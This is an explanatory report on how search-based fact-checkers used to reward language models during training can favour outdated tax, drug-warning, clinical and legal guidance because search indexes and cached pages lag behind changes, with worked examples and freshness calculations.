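# Outdated guidance and slow search indexes in the checking of time-sensitive professional claims

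## Claims that expire and the verifiers that check them

AI developers train some language models using a second model that checks facts. The checker searches the web for evidence about an answer's claims and judges whether the evidence supports them. Its verdict becomes a reward, and training makes answers with a high reward more common. This method suits facts that don't change. But in medicine, drug safety, tax and regulation, the right answer can change on a known day, when an agency or legislature replaces a rule. Pages with the old rule stay online, and stored copies of them stay in use. A checker that relies on those pages can reward the outdated answer and penalize the current one.

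The US standard deduction, the amount a taxpayer may subtract from income before tax without listing individual expenses, is an example of a figure that expired. On October 22, 2024, the US tax agency, the IRS (2024), announced that a single filer's deduction for tax year 2025 would be $15,000, up $400 from the year before. The corresponding table is in *Rev. Proc. 2024-40* (IRS, 2024). On July 4, 2025, the One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act raised the amount to $15,750 for tax years beginning after December 31, 2024, so the new figure applied to all of 2025 even though the year was already half over. The IRS (2025) included the new figure in its annual announcement on October 9, and the *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (IRS, 2025) of November 3 printed the order that strikes out the old table. For someone whose top tax rate is 22%, the extra $750 deduction reduces tax by $165.

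The $15,000 figure is still online in several places. The October 2024 announcement remains on the agency's site, under a notice that it is historical and may not reflect current law. A second copy, from the IRS (2024) e-mail list, is on the mailing service's site. The IRS's *Form 1040-ES* (2025), which people use to work out their quarterly payments, dates from January 2025 and lists $15,000 under the heading "What's New". The original table is also online, and its only warning is a general caution, near the front of the document, to look for further guidance if the law changes after October 22, 2024. The October 2025 announcement has the right figure for 2025, but its headline is about tax year 2026 and it introduces the 2025 figure in a parenthesis.

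### How a verifier checks a claim

A search-augmented verifier retrieves documents for a claim and has a language model judge the claim against them. It uses search because language models are unreliable judges on their own. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) ruled out a judge without search because even the best models are prone to making things up when they assess a long answer. They turned instead to a procedure that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had designed in *VERISCORE* for grading finished models.

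Suppose the answer to be checked is that a single filer can deduct $15,750 for tax year 2025 and a married couple filing jointly can deduct $31,500. A language model first splits this answer into two claims that can be true or false separately. VeriScore uses each claim, word for word, as a search query. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) has a model write two queries per claim, so that the search is less likely to return only pages that agree with a single wording.

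The search returns a ranked list of results. VeriScore keeps up to ten and takes the title, link and snippet (the line or two of text shown under a link) from each. It does not open the page, so in the tax example the snippet may include the sentence about $15,000 but not the notice that the page is historical. A language model then compares the claim with the list and gives a verdict, and a program adds up the verdicts. FactSearch reports the share of claims that passed. Training systems turn such counts into a reward, using different formulas.

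An average answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and 23 searches, according to *VeriFastScore* (2025), and checking it takes roughly 60 calls to models and search engines and about 100 seconds. Chen and colleagues at Meta cut the time to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) saved time by searching less often. They gathered web pages for each training question once, before training began, and scored every later answer against those stored pages. Their verifier compares the whole answer with the stored text instead of splitting it into claims, and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one.

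If the search returns only pages from before July 2025, every result that mentions a single filer's deduction gives $15,000. Under VeriScore's rules, a claim is supported only if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none, so the correct figure of $15,750 fails and $15,000 passes. The whole-answer check also scores the right figure 0 and the wrong one 1. Both verifiers compare the answers with the evidence correctly, but the evidence is out of date.

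A mixture of old and new pages is better, though less so than one might hope. Song and colleagues class a claim as inconclusive if some results support it and others contradict it, and in scoring they merge "inconclusive" and "contradicted" into "unsupported". One old page among the ten can therefore be enough to make the right figure count as unsupported, although the wrong figure then gets the same score. They merged the categories because both were rare. Of 320 claims that people checked by hand, only 9 were contradicted and only 7 had evidence on both sides. But those claims came from general material, such as biographies and history questions, whereas a tax figure that changed in the middle of the year is the kind of claim that has pages on both sides.

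FactSearch also tends to fail a claim when its sources conflict. Fang and Mackenzie defend this as the safer mistake, since a person can look into the flagged claim afterwards. That is reasonable when a person reviews the results, but in training the verdict goes straight into the reward and nobody looks into the flag. *OpenFC* (2026), a more recent fact-checking system, at least has separate verdicts for refuted claims, conflicting evidence and too little information.

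### From verdict to training

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do. A language model's policy determines how likely it is to give each possible answer to a question, and training changes those likelihoods.

Both training systems described above do this in the same basic way. The policy answers one question several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and the verifier scores each answer. The training program then adjusts the policy to make answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. It repeats this process with other questions.

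Suppose the policy answers the deduction question eight times, giving the correct figure of $15,750 five times and the outdated $15,000 three times. A verifier with old pages scores the five correct answers 0 and the three wrong ones 1. The average score is 3/8, so the program makes the wrong answers more likely and the correct ones less likely. This happens even though most of the answers were correct, because the program uses only the scores to adjust the policy.

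Two things limit the damage. First, if all eight answers give the same figure, they all score the average, so the policy gets no training signal about the deduction from that question. Second, both teams penalize the policy for drifting far from the model they started with. This penalty slows good and bad changes alike because it doesn't depend on which figure is right.

### Dates and errors

"The standard deduction for a single filer in tax year 2025 is $15,000" is a time-sensitive claim, meaning its truth depends on the date. It was true in March 2025 and false in August. The tax year is part of the claim and is separate from that date. The IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*, a web page for individuals and workers, lists $15,750 for 2025 and $16,100 for 2026. Someone who files a 2025 return late, in December 2026, still needs the 2025 figure.

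A rule is valid from the day it takes effect until it is replaced or its issuer withdraws it. For the tax year 2025 deduction, the valid answer was $15,000 from October 22, 2024 until July 4, 2025, and has been $15,750 since. Retroactive laws complicate this slightly. The IRS's *How Your Tax Bill or Refund May Be Different* (2026), a notice for filers, notes that some changes in the July 2025 law apply from the beginning of 2025. The deduction that finally applied to wages from February 2025 was therefore $15,750, though nobody could have given that answer in February.

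The as-of date, the date for which a verifier should judge the claim, settles such cases. It is often today. But if the dispute is over whether an accountant gave sound advice on April 15, 2025, when the first quarterly payment was due, the as-of date is April 15, 2025, and $15,000 is correct regardless of today's date. An answer is current if it is right for the as-of date, and outdated if it was right earlier but no longer applies at that date. For a question about the law as it stands in December 2026, $15,750 is current and $15,000 is outdated.

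Few verifiers receive an as-of date. *OpenFC* comes close, since it takes each claim together with an evidence cutoff date. The cutoff excludes documents that are too new but not those that are too old, so with a cutoff in December 2025, the October 2024 announcement is still admissible evidence.

Two errors can follow. In a false rejection, the verifier marks a current answer as wrong or unsupported, as when it rejects $15,750 after finding only old pages. In a false acceptance, it marks an outdated answer as right, as when it accepts $15,000. Both errors occur when the search returns only old pages, but a false acceptance can also occur without a false rejection. If the verifier uses the claim itself as the search query, the results should favor pages that contain the claimed figure, so it may find support for both $15,750 and $15,000 and accept both. False rejections are likely to be most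 common just after a change, while few pages have the new figure, and false acceptances are likely to continue for as long as the old pages are easy to find.

A verifier's average accuracy is a poor measure of either error. FactSearch, running on the language model GPT-4, judged 91% of claims correctly on a test set of 50 questions and answers, but the reported results do not separate out claims whose right answer had recently changed.

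### Where old information gets in

The source page may itself be old. Form 1040-ES is an official document on an official site, and its figure was correct when the IRS issued it. Agencies also leave some official material unchanged on purpose. In August 2025, a month after the law passed, the IRS (2025) announced that it would not change that year's withholding tables and told employers to keep using their existing procedures. Employers could rely on that guidance to run payroll, but it was poor evidence about the deduction.

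A verifier may also rely on an outdated copy of a page. A search engine answers from an index, a stored record of pages it has visited, and the index lag is the time between a change at the source and its appearance in search results. An evidence cache, like the stored set in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, is a collection of documents that developers fetch once and reuse to score answers during training. A cache filled in June 2025 would have held no page with the correct figure, $15,750, because the law did not yet exist. Every page in it would have been accurate when fetched, but a training run that autumn would still have penalized the correct answer. Live search avoids this problem, though Fang and Mackenzie expect their own results to vary as the web and its indexes change, even if the verifier stays the same.

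The verifier also draws on what its language model absorbed from its training text. If that text ends in early 2025, it will include $15,000 many times but $15,750, as a deduction for that year, hardly at all. The problem of outdated guidance comes mainly from old pages and old stored copies. The model's training matters when it adds to that problem, for instance when the evidence is mixed and the familiar figure tips the verdict.

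These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. In *Latest Standard Deduction for Single Tax Payers*, tax-software forum user bamcat1 (2025) reported that Microsoft's Copilot gave $15,000 as the official figure and attributed $15,750 to other companies' early estimates. This is a single post without a transcript, and Copilot could have got the number from an old page, a lagging index or its training text. In CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*, Caroline Bruckner, a tax professor at American University, blamed the web pages. She said the IRS site has to keep what was true in 2020 alongside what was true in 2025, and a chatbot may summarize deductions that no longer exist.

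A test by the personal-finance site NerdWallet only partly fits that account. Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes 63 conversations in which three testers asked three chatbots seven questions. The chatbots got nearly all of the IRS quiz questions right. In some of the other conversations, they gave a standard deduction that was off by nearly $3,000 or offered a credit for a new electric car that was no longer available. The deduction error is about four times the size of the July 2025 change, too large for that change to explain, so those chatbots were either using much older figures or making some other kind of mistake.

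## How guidance changes in medicine, drug safety, tax and regulation

The standard deduction is fairly easy to track because one agency publishes it, it normally changes once a year, and accountants know roughly when to look. Treatment recommendations, drug warnings and regulations change on other schedules, and their old versions stay online for different reasons. The share of a verifier's evidence that is out of date therefore depends on the kind of claim it is checking.

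### Clinical guidelines

A clinical guideline recommends how doctors should prevent or treat a condition, based on a review of the research. Medical societies and public bodies, such as the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), write many of them. No single register holds all the official texts. The authoritative version is the latest one the issuing body has published, on its own site or in a journal, and it normally applies from the day of publication.

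*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) examined 17 guidelines from a US government agency that were still in circulation. The researchers surveyed the panel members who had written them and searched for new evidence up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could not reach a conclusion about the last. They estimated that a tenth of guidelines are out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and they advised checking each one every three years.

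A guideline can also be sound overall while some of its recommendations are out of date. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites an estimate that about 20% of recommendations go out of date within three years. The estimate is based on 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines. Of these recommendations, 92% were still valid after one year and 78% after four. The guidelines had about 60 recommendations each, so a typical one would have about a dozen out of date after three years. The estimate is rough because the reviewers often disagreed about which new studies were important enough to call for a change.

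In this research, guidance is "out of date" when new evidence calls for a revision, whether or not the issuer has made one. The revision can come much later. *Updated recommendations* found a median of 7.2 years (range 4.3 to 9) between the old and new versions of nine guidelines that NICE had revised. The sample excluded guidelines still waiting for their first revision, so the typical wait is probably longer.

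The official recommendation therefore stands for years, although newer trials may contradict it. It remains valid until NICE replaces or withdraws it. During those years, a verifier can still check a claim about what NICE recommends against the published text. A claim about which treatment works best is much harder to check, and an old guideline is weak evidence for it.

In October 2026 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists published new guidelines on treating menopausal symptoms, its first in 12 years according to *ההתנפלות על מדבקות לגיל המעבר*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet about the rush to buy menopause patches. A 2015 web page that accurately summarized the college's previous advice could have stayed current for eleven years, then become outdated, wherever the new guidelines differ, on the day they came out.

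It is hard to predict when a guideline will go out of date. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* reports that 14 of 35 handbooks for guideline writers recommend a review within two or three years, but the writers find that timetable hard to keep. In *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) argued that fixed review dates work poorly, because a full update may waste money in a slow-moving field, while a guideline in a fast-moving field can go out of date before its review is due.

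*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) describes how NICE instead used "living" guidelines for COVID-19, in which staff watch the evidence continuously and change a recommendation when something triggers an update. This should shorten the time that a bad recommendation stays official, but a recommendation can also change on any day, without a new edition to draw attention to it.

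Copies of old recommendations usually remain in circulation after a guideline is replaced. Journals keep what they have published, and hospital protocols, textbooks and patient leaflets often repeat a recommendation without naming the edition it came from.

### Drug warnings

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the label of every prescription drug. The label is a long document for prescribers, with the most serious risks in a boxed warning at the top. The current label is authoritative, and the agency's Drugs@FDA database holds updates. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* reported hundreds of safety-related label changes a year across all drugs. Each change is hard to predict because it depends on new trial results, reports of side effects and discussions with the manufacturer.

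The FDA often tells the public about a risk before the label changes. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* lists the dates for three drugs:

| Drug and risk | First FDA notice | Label change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin (antibiotic), severe liver injury | January 2006 | June 2006 | about 5 months |
| Exenatide (diabetes drug), pancreatitis | October 2007 | January 2008 | about 3 months |
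| Varenicline (stop-smoking drug), suicidal behavior | November 2007 | January 2008 | about 2 months |

During those months, two official sources gave different information. Varenicline's label had no such warning in December 2007, so a verifier that checked only the label would have missed the risk described in the FDA's notice.

Varenicline (Chantix) later also gained a boxed warning and then lost it. In the trial that led to the reversal, which Racoosin (2025) described in a conference talk, serious psychiatric side effects were about as common with varenicline as in the other treatment groups, whether or not people had a psychiatric history. After an advisory committee discussed the results in 2016, the FDA removed the boxed warning. It kept a revised statement about psychiatric effects among the ordinary warnings, as well as the patient leaflet. A 2012 page about the boxed warning is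 therefore outdated, but the label did not return to its pre-2008 form.

Hormone therapy for menopausal symptoms is a larger and more recent case. After large trials found raised risks, the FDA began adding warnings to these products in 2003, eventually including a boxed warning about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. On November 10, 2025, the FDA (2025) asked manufacturers to remove all three risks from the boxed warning. Some experts objected that the agency had not first consulted its independent advisers.

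Saying "the warning is gone" would overstate the request. It called for removing the dementia warning from the label entirely, but products that act throughout the body would keep their information on cardiovascular disease and breast cancer, lower down in the label. Those containing only estrogen would also keep a boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining. A verifier could therefore correctly find that a product's label still warns of breast cancer but its boxed warning no longer does.

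No label changed that day. The Independent's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) correctly used the future tense and put the number of products at more than 20. The first six approvals came about three months later, on February 12, 2026, according to *FDA approves labeling changes for six menopausal hormone therapy products* (Eglovitch, 2026). By then, 29 companies had submitted proposed changes, the FDA reported. Three estrogen patches followed on October 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

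By ynet's account, that brought the total to nine products in almost a year, and the FDA was still working on the rest. So at the end of October 2026, more than half of the products still had the old boxed warning. The answer to "Does menopausal hormone therapy have a boxed warning about breast cancer?" therefore depended on the product. A verifier relying on the November 2025 announcement would reject correct statements about products whose labels had not changed, and one relying on an old label would make the same mistake about products with new labels.

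The date on a page does not always show when its text last changed. The FDA's announcement is still dated November 10, 2025, but it ends with the statement that the prescribing information "has been updated on these MHT [menopausal hormone therapy] products". The agency must have added that line later, since it approved the first changes the following February.

Sources that copy a drug's label, such as the labels of generic versions, can be updated much later than the original. GaBI Journal's *Brand name and generics labels don't match* reported that the labels disagreed about side effects for 68% of drugs with more than one manufacturer. Most of the differences were small, but some labels were out of date. The rules caused part of the delay by making generic manufacturers wait until the brand-name company had changed its label.

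*Researchers say FDA should take more active role*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a study of Wikipedia pages about drugs with new safety warnings. Editors added the FDA's information to 41% of the pages within two weeks and to another 23% later, leaving 36% without it.

The evidence on the drug reference works that doctors and pharmacists use is more about completeness than delay. UCSF's *Drug information resources may miss parts of boxed warnings* (2011) describes a comparison of reference summaries with the official labels of 71 drugs, which found 52 major discrepancies. A reference work can therefore be up to date and still omit part of a warning. Delay is less of a problem for news items. The reference service epocrates reported the first six approvals of hormone therapy label updates on February 16, 2026, four days after they happened, in *Six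 menopausal hormone therapies receive first round of FDA‑approved label updates* (2026). The article's date does not show when epocrates revised its own entries for the drugs.

The best measurement of delay comes from *The timeliness of health plan drug coverage policy changes* (Enright, Beinfeld and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 17 large US health plans after 87 drug label revisions between 2019 and 2022. These revisions changed which patients a drug was approved for, so the results apply to safety warnings only by analogy. Among 858 coverage policies that needed a change, the median delay was 29.7 weeks, and 22% had not changed after two years. Plans reacted faster when the FDA narrowed a drug's use (21.4 weeks) than when it widened it (32.1 weeks). Median delays for individual plans ranged from 15.1 to 55.4 weeks.

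Enright and colleagues left out another 160 policies because those policies deferred to the FDA label. A policy that covers a drug "in accordance with FDA labeling" stays current when the label changes, but one that copies the minimum age from the label goes out of date. The same is true of web pages, but a verifier can't check a specific claim against a page that only points to the label.

Some of the delay comes from how the work is organized. When the FDA ended sales of the painkiller valdecoxib on April 7, 2005, staff at the health website NetWellness updated every page that mentioned it within 18 hours, according to *Responding Rapidly to FDA Drug Withdrawals*. The same job had taken weeks for the related drug rofecoxib six months earlier. The valdecoxib update was faster because, under a new procedure, staff received the FDA's e-mail alerts and added a link to a single warning page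 instead of rewriting each article.

### Tax figures

US law ties many tax amounts to inflation, and the IRS recalculates them each autumn for the following year. It released the latest amounts on November 5, 2026. Sweet (2026), in *IRS raises 2027 standard deduction and child tax credit*, reported that a single filer's standard deduction rises from $16,100 for 2026 to $16,600 for 2027, and the maximum child tax credit from $2,200 to $2,300 per child. Mundo Now's *IRS* (2026) reported nearly 70 adjusted provisions. The full tables are in Revenue Procedure 2026-35, which is the official document for checking a figure.

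Tax is the most predictable of the four fields. The announcement date for new figures varies (October 22 in 2024, October 9 in 2025, November 5 in 2026), but for most people the figures always apply to income from January 1. Congress also sets some expiry dates years ahead. The deductions for tips and overtime, and the extra $6,000 deduction for people aged 65 and over, end after tax year 2028 unless Congress extends them. Their limits do not rise with inflation, so a 2025 page that gives the $25,000 limit on deductible tips should still be right in 2028, although its standard deduction would be three years old.

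The long notice period creates a different problem, because the newest figure is often the wrong one. In December 2026, three standard deductions for single filers are in use. Someone filing a late 2025 return needs $15,750, someone preparing to file a 2026 return in early 2027 needs $16,100, and someone planning for the 2027 tax year needs $16,600. Mundo Now warns readers not to confuse the 2027 amounts with those for the coming filing season.

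Headlines add to the confusion about tax years. Hindustan Times' *IRS new tax brackets* offers takeaways for "2027 filings", but its figures are for tax year 2026, because people file those returns in 2027. A search for the 2027 standard deduction could easily return both that article, which accurately gives $16,100 for tax year 2026, and another that accurately gives $16,600 for tax year 2027. The difference in tax owed is modest in this case. The Associated Press calculates that a single filer earning $60,000 owes $5,020 under the 2026 figures and $4,952 under the 2027 figures.

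Changes within a year are rarer and harder to anticipate. The July 2025 law changed other amounts besides the standard deduction, including the child tax credit and the limits on deducting business equipment (Bloomberg Law, *IRS Rev. Proc.: 2026 Inflation-Adjusted Tax Items Following OBBBA*, 2025). For the 97 days between the law and the IRS's October announcement, the statute had the new figures while the IRS table for 2025 still had the old ones. A verifier that treated the table as authoritative during that period would have checked claims against outdated figures.

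The IRS can't simply delete the old material that Bruckner described to CBS News, because people who file late, correct earlier returns or face audits need the figures for the tax year involved.

### Regulations and statutes

Legislatures and agencies mostly change the law by amendment. An amendment rarely reprints the whole text. It lists the words to be replaced in a section and the date the change takes effect. An editor then adds the change to a consolidated text, which is the full law with all amendments included. Most people read the consolidated text, so if the editing is delayed, they see the old rule.

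The United States has two main consolidated versions of its federal regulations. The official Code of Federal Regulations comes out once a year, with about a quarter of its 50 titles revised on the first day of each January, April, July and October. The eCFR, an online version, is updated daily but is not the official legal edition. The food and drug title is revised on April 1. If a drug rule changes on April 2, the eCFR should show the new text within days, but the official edition will keep the old text until the following April.

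Agencies must publish new rules in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, generally at least 30 days before the rules take effect. A verifier that retrieves a notice during that period can mistake a future rule for the current one.

The UK government's site, legislation.gov.uk, has a similar editing delay. Its editors work amendments into the text, and a notice above each provision lists any changes they have not yet made. A careful reader can follow the list to the amending law. But a search snippet or a stored extract may omit the notice, leaving no sign that the wording is old.

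Germany has no public, legally authoritative database of past consolidated statutes in machine-readable form, according to *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026). The researchers needed earlier versions of German statutes to test language models on legal questions, so they used buzer.de, a private site with unofficial versions and the dates on which each was in force.

One of their questions concerns section 574b of the German Civil Code, which governs how tenants object to the termination of a lease. Until the end of 2024, the objection had to be in writing with a handwritten signature. Since January 1, 2025, it only has to be in "text form", a readable statement in a durable form that names the sender. A landlord gives notice on February 10, 2025, and the tenant objects by e-mail ten days later. The landlord rejects the objection because it is not a signed letter.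 The e-mail is valid under the new rule, though it would not have been two months earlier.

Old advice about this requirement is only partly wrong. A tenant who follows a 2023 web page and sends a signed letter still meets the requirement, because a signed letter is also a readable statement that names its sender. But the page's claim that an e-mail is not enough is now false. A verifier that discards the page for its age therefore loses good evidence about letters along with bad evidence about e-mail.

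Old law also still applies to events that happened while it was in force. In another question from Prior and colleagues, police stop a driver on March 3, 2017, on suspicion of drunk driving. The officer orders a blood sample without asking a judge, though one is available. That was unlawful at the time. Since August 24, 2017, the law has allowed police to order the sample themselves in such cases, so applying today's text to the March stop gives the wrong answer.

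Any single provision rarely changes, and many amendments don't affect its substance. Prior and colleagues counted only changes that affected something like a right, a deadline or an amount, and excluded purely editorial ones. Even across six major German statutes, including the civil code and the income tax act, they found too few changes after November 2024 to build a set of questions that each depended on several provisions.

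### How the four fields compare

The ratings in the last column are estimates based on how each field publishes and copies its texts, because the studies above did not count old pages still online.

| Field | Rate of change | Predictability of the date | Old copies left online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | About 20% of recommendations need revision within three years, but NICE's revised editions came a median of 7.2 years apart | Low: reviews slip, and living guidelines can change on any day | Many: journal articles, hospital protocols, leaflets and textbooks, often without an edition or date |
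| Drug warnings | Hundreds of safety-related label changes a year across all drugs | Low: the FDA's notice may come months before the label change, and products change at different times | Many: earlier labels, generic labels, reference works, insurers' policies and news reports |
| Tax figures | Yearly for amounts tied to inflation, with occasional changes within a year | High for the yearly adjustment, low for new laws | Very many: the IRS keeps past years' pages, and news sites publish new articles every year |
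| Regulations and statutes | Rare for a single provision, constant for the law as a whole | High once the amendment is published | Many: annual editions, texts awaiting amendment, private copies and legal advice pages |

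## How search indexes and stored pages fall behind

When the IRS edits a page, a search engine keeps showing the old text until it fetches the page again. Some of the search engine's copies are hours old and others are months old, so a verifier that relies on them reads pages as they stood on different days.

### From a web page to a search result

A crawler, a program that downloads pages, first has to find the page. It follows links from pages it already knows and reads sitemaps, the lists of addresses that site owners publish for crawlers. The search engine then indexes the page by extracting the text and storing it in a searchable form. Indexing also takes time, though usually less than the wait for the crawler.

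Ranking decides the order of the pages that match a query. It adds no delay itself, but it can hide a new page for weeks. Search engines treat links from other sites as a sign of quality, and a page published last week has had little time to collect any. A verifier like VeriScore, which keeps at most ten results, would miss the page if it ranked eleventh.

Finally, a search engine normally takes the snippet from its stored copy of the page, so an old copy produces an old snippet. Some search services for AI systems have a language model write a summary instead. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) compared both kinds, using an agent that chose which pages to open based on the snippets. The agent solved 57% of a set of research tasks with Brave, which extracts text from the page, and 64% with Tavily, which returns written summaries. Summaries can be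 useful, but writing them adds another step at which a qualifier such as "for tax year 2025" can be lost.

### New pages and changed pages

An issuer can announce a change on a new page or edit an existing one. The delays are different.

Search engines can index new pages quickly. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), researchers published test pages on subjects with little other coverage, and Google indexed the more visible ones within 48 hours. AI companies' crawlers had to discover the pages separately, so the researchers allowed ten days before questioning chatbots. Indexing used to be much slower. Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness* cites a 1999 study in which new pages took up to six months to reach popular search engines.

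Google tells site owners to expect a wait of a few days to a few weeks before it recrawls a changed page, and repeated requests don't shorten the wait. Only the people who manage a page can request a recrawl. John Mueller of Google gave a wider range in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Recrawls URLs At Different Rates*, from several times a day for fresh news stories to once every few months for old ones. The slow recrawling of old pages is a problem for guidance, because an agency would use the old page to announce that a figure no longer applies. Deleting the page doesn't help immediately either, since Google may take weeks or months to detect the deletion.

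The differences arise partly because Google limits its crawling of each site according to how much traffic the server can handle and how much Google wants the pages, as its *Optimize your crawl budget* describes. Google crawls popular pages more often. Site owners can help by listing the date of each page's last change in their sitemap, but a specialist guideline with few readers is still at a disadvantage. The delays may also affect Google's AI products, because Search and Gemini share crawling infrastructure, according to Google's *Latest documentation updates*.

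### Copies inside AI search services

AI companies can also store copies of pages, so a verifier who opens a page through their services may receive a version stored for an earlier user. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured this between September and November 2026. They set up their own websites, put unguessable codes in the pages and logged every request that reached their servers. Then they asked AI services for the codes on a page one at a time. If a service gave a new code correctly without sending a new request, it must have used a stored copy.

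OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused stored copies of pages across users and largely ignored websites' instructions on how long others may keep a copy. After a page changed, their answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. The services also stored failures, so a page that had once failed to load could stay out of answers after its owner had fixed it. That could matter if an agency's site crashes under heavy traffic on the day of an announcement.

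Chen and colleagues also found that none of the services read text that appears only after a script runs, and that xAI read only the first half megabyte of a page. All of the services would therefore miss a warning banner added by a script, and xAI would also miss an amendment near the end of a very long document.

A day's delay is short compared with the weeks a recrawl can take, but some systems read only from an index or fetch live pages only as a last resort. According to Google's *URL context*, the tool that lets Gemini read a given web address tries Google's index first and fetches the live page only if the index has no copy. Gemini may therefore get the previous version of a page that the IRS edited an hour ago, though it should get the current text of a page that the IRS first published an hour ago.

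OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a search setting that uses only stored pages. The setting is for organizations with strict data rules, including some in healthcare and government, and may be on by default in regulated workspaces. OpenAI does not guarantee when it will refresh any particular page, and the results may not show when it stored a copy. For the latest information, OpenAI recommends live search or official documents. Developers have a similar choice with OpenAI's *web search* tool, which is live by default but also has a "cached" mode.

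Anthropic's fetch tool returns a retrieval time with each page, but the documentation for the *web fetch tool* warns that the content may not be the latest version. In Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, a developer describes what was probably such a case. Claude kept answering that Slack's documentation set limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters, even after repeated checks. The live page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters, as ChatGPT had answered. The developer inferred that Claude had read a stored copy. If so, Claude had found the right page but rejected the current answer because its copy was out of date.

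It has become harder for outsiders to check such explanations. Google's results used to link to its stored copy of each page, but Google removed the links in early 2024 and disabled the equivalent search command that September, as Search Engine Land's *Google Search completely kills the cache feature* reported. Danny Sullivan of Google said the feature dated from a time when pages often failed to load. Google now links to the Wayback Machine, according to Search Engine Journal, but those copies are made by the Internet Archive on a different schedule. Site owners can still inspect Google's version of their own pages, but someone auditing a verifier can't do this for an IRS page.

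### How long a copy stays right

Cho and Garcia-Molina studied how to keep stored copies of web pages fresh, using a collection of 42 million pages at Stanford. They assumed that each page changes at random at an average rate λ, and that the chance of a change doesn't depend on when the last one happened. Under these assumptions, the probability that a copy of age t still matches the live page is e^(−λt).

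If a crawler refetches the page at regular intervals, f times a year, the age of its copy rises from zero to 1/f and then starts again. Averaging e^(−λt) over that interval gives the average freshness:

(1 − e^(−r))/r, where r = λ/f

Here r is the average number of changes between two visits. For a page that changes once a year on average, λ is 1 and the results are:

| Copy | Calculation | Chance that it matches the live page |
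|---|---|---|
| Refetched every 30 days | r = 30/365 ≈ 0.082 | 96% on average |
| Frozen six months ago | e^(−0.5) | 61% |
| Frozen a year ago | e^(−1) | 37% |

When a page changes at random, once a year on average, some years have two or more changes and 37% have none. This explains the last figure, which may look high. An evidence cache consists of stored copies like these, which are not updated.

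A crawler that visits a page as often as the page changes has an up-to-date copy only 63% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes slightly more than twice as many visits.

A change to a page doesn't always change the answer, though. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, searched the web for about 8,000 questions and refetched the resulting pages over seven days. They estimated that half the pages for slow-changing facts, such as company and government policies, would change within 16 days. For facts that never change, the estimate was only 22 days, so many edits must have been irrelevant to the question. A language model reviewed 396 changes and classified 34.3% as affecting the answer. If that share also held for the slow-changing facts, half their answers would change within about 47 days, compared with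 16 days for the pages.

### Errors after a known date

With professional rules, errors are concentrated just after a change rather than spread evenly across the year, so an average freshness of 96% is not reassuring.

Suppose many pages change on the same known day each year, and a crawler visits each page every 30 days, with the visits spread evenly over that period. Each copy is out of date for an average of 15 days, or 4% of the year, so average freshness is 96%. But 97% of the copies are still out of date one day after the change, 77% after a week, and 53% after two weeks. All of them are current from day 30 until the next change.

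People are likely to ask about a change in the weeks after it happens, when stored copies may still be out of date. If half of a year's questions came evenly over the first 30 days, 25% of all questions would turn up an old copy, about six times the share implied by the yearly average.

The errors also occur together. If ten pages change independently and each copy is 96% fresh, the chance that more than half the copies are old at the same moment is less than one in a million. But if a new law affects all ten pages and their owners correct them that same day, there is a 71% chance that all ten copies in the index are still old one day later, in which case a verifier that follows the majority would be confident in the wrong answer.

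Cho and Garcia-Molina tested their random-change model on about 720,000 pages, which they fetched daily for four months in 1999. The model fitted well, though they warned that pages updated at regular intervals might not follow it. In the Google paper *Keeping a Search Engine Index Fresh*, Grimes, Ford and Tassone report that most earlier studies found fewer than 5% of pages inconsistent with the model. A general search engine can tolerate so few exceptions, but they may include many of the pages a verifier needs to check tax figures.

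### Which pages to fetch again

Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that visiting pages more often because they change more often can be a poor use of a limited number of visits. In one of their examples, a crawler can make one visit a day, and must choose between a page that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day. Visiting the slower page keeps its stored copy up to date for an expected extra six hours, compared with 40 minutes for the faster page.

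In another example, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the crawler can make five visits in total. The schedule with the highest average freshness gives them 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 visits. The page that changes most often gets none because its copy would soon be out of date again.

The choice of visit schedule can greatly affect how many stored copies are fresh. Using the change rates they had seen on real websites, and assuming an average of one visit per page per month, they predicted that 12% of copies would be fresh if visits were proportional to each page's rate of change, 57% if every page were visited equally often, and 62% under the best schedule.

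This result depends on counting every outdated copy as equally bad, however long it has been outdated. When the researchers instead minimized the average time that copies had been out of date, the page that changed fastest got the most visits of the five, but only slightly more than the slowest (1.09 a day against 0.84).

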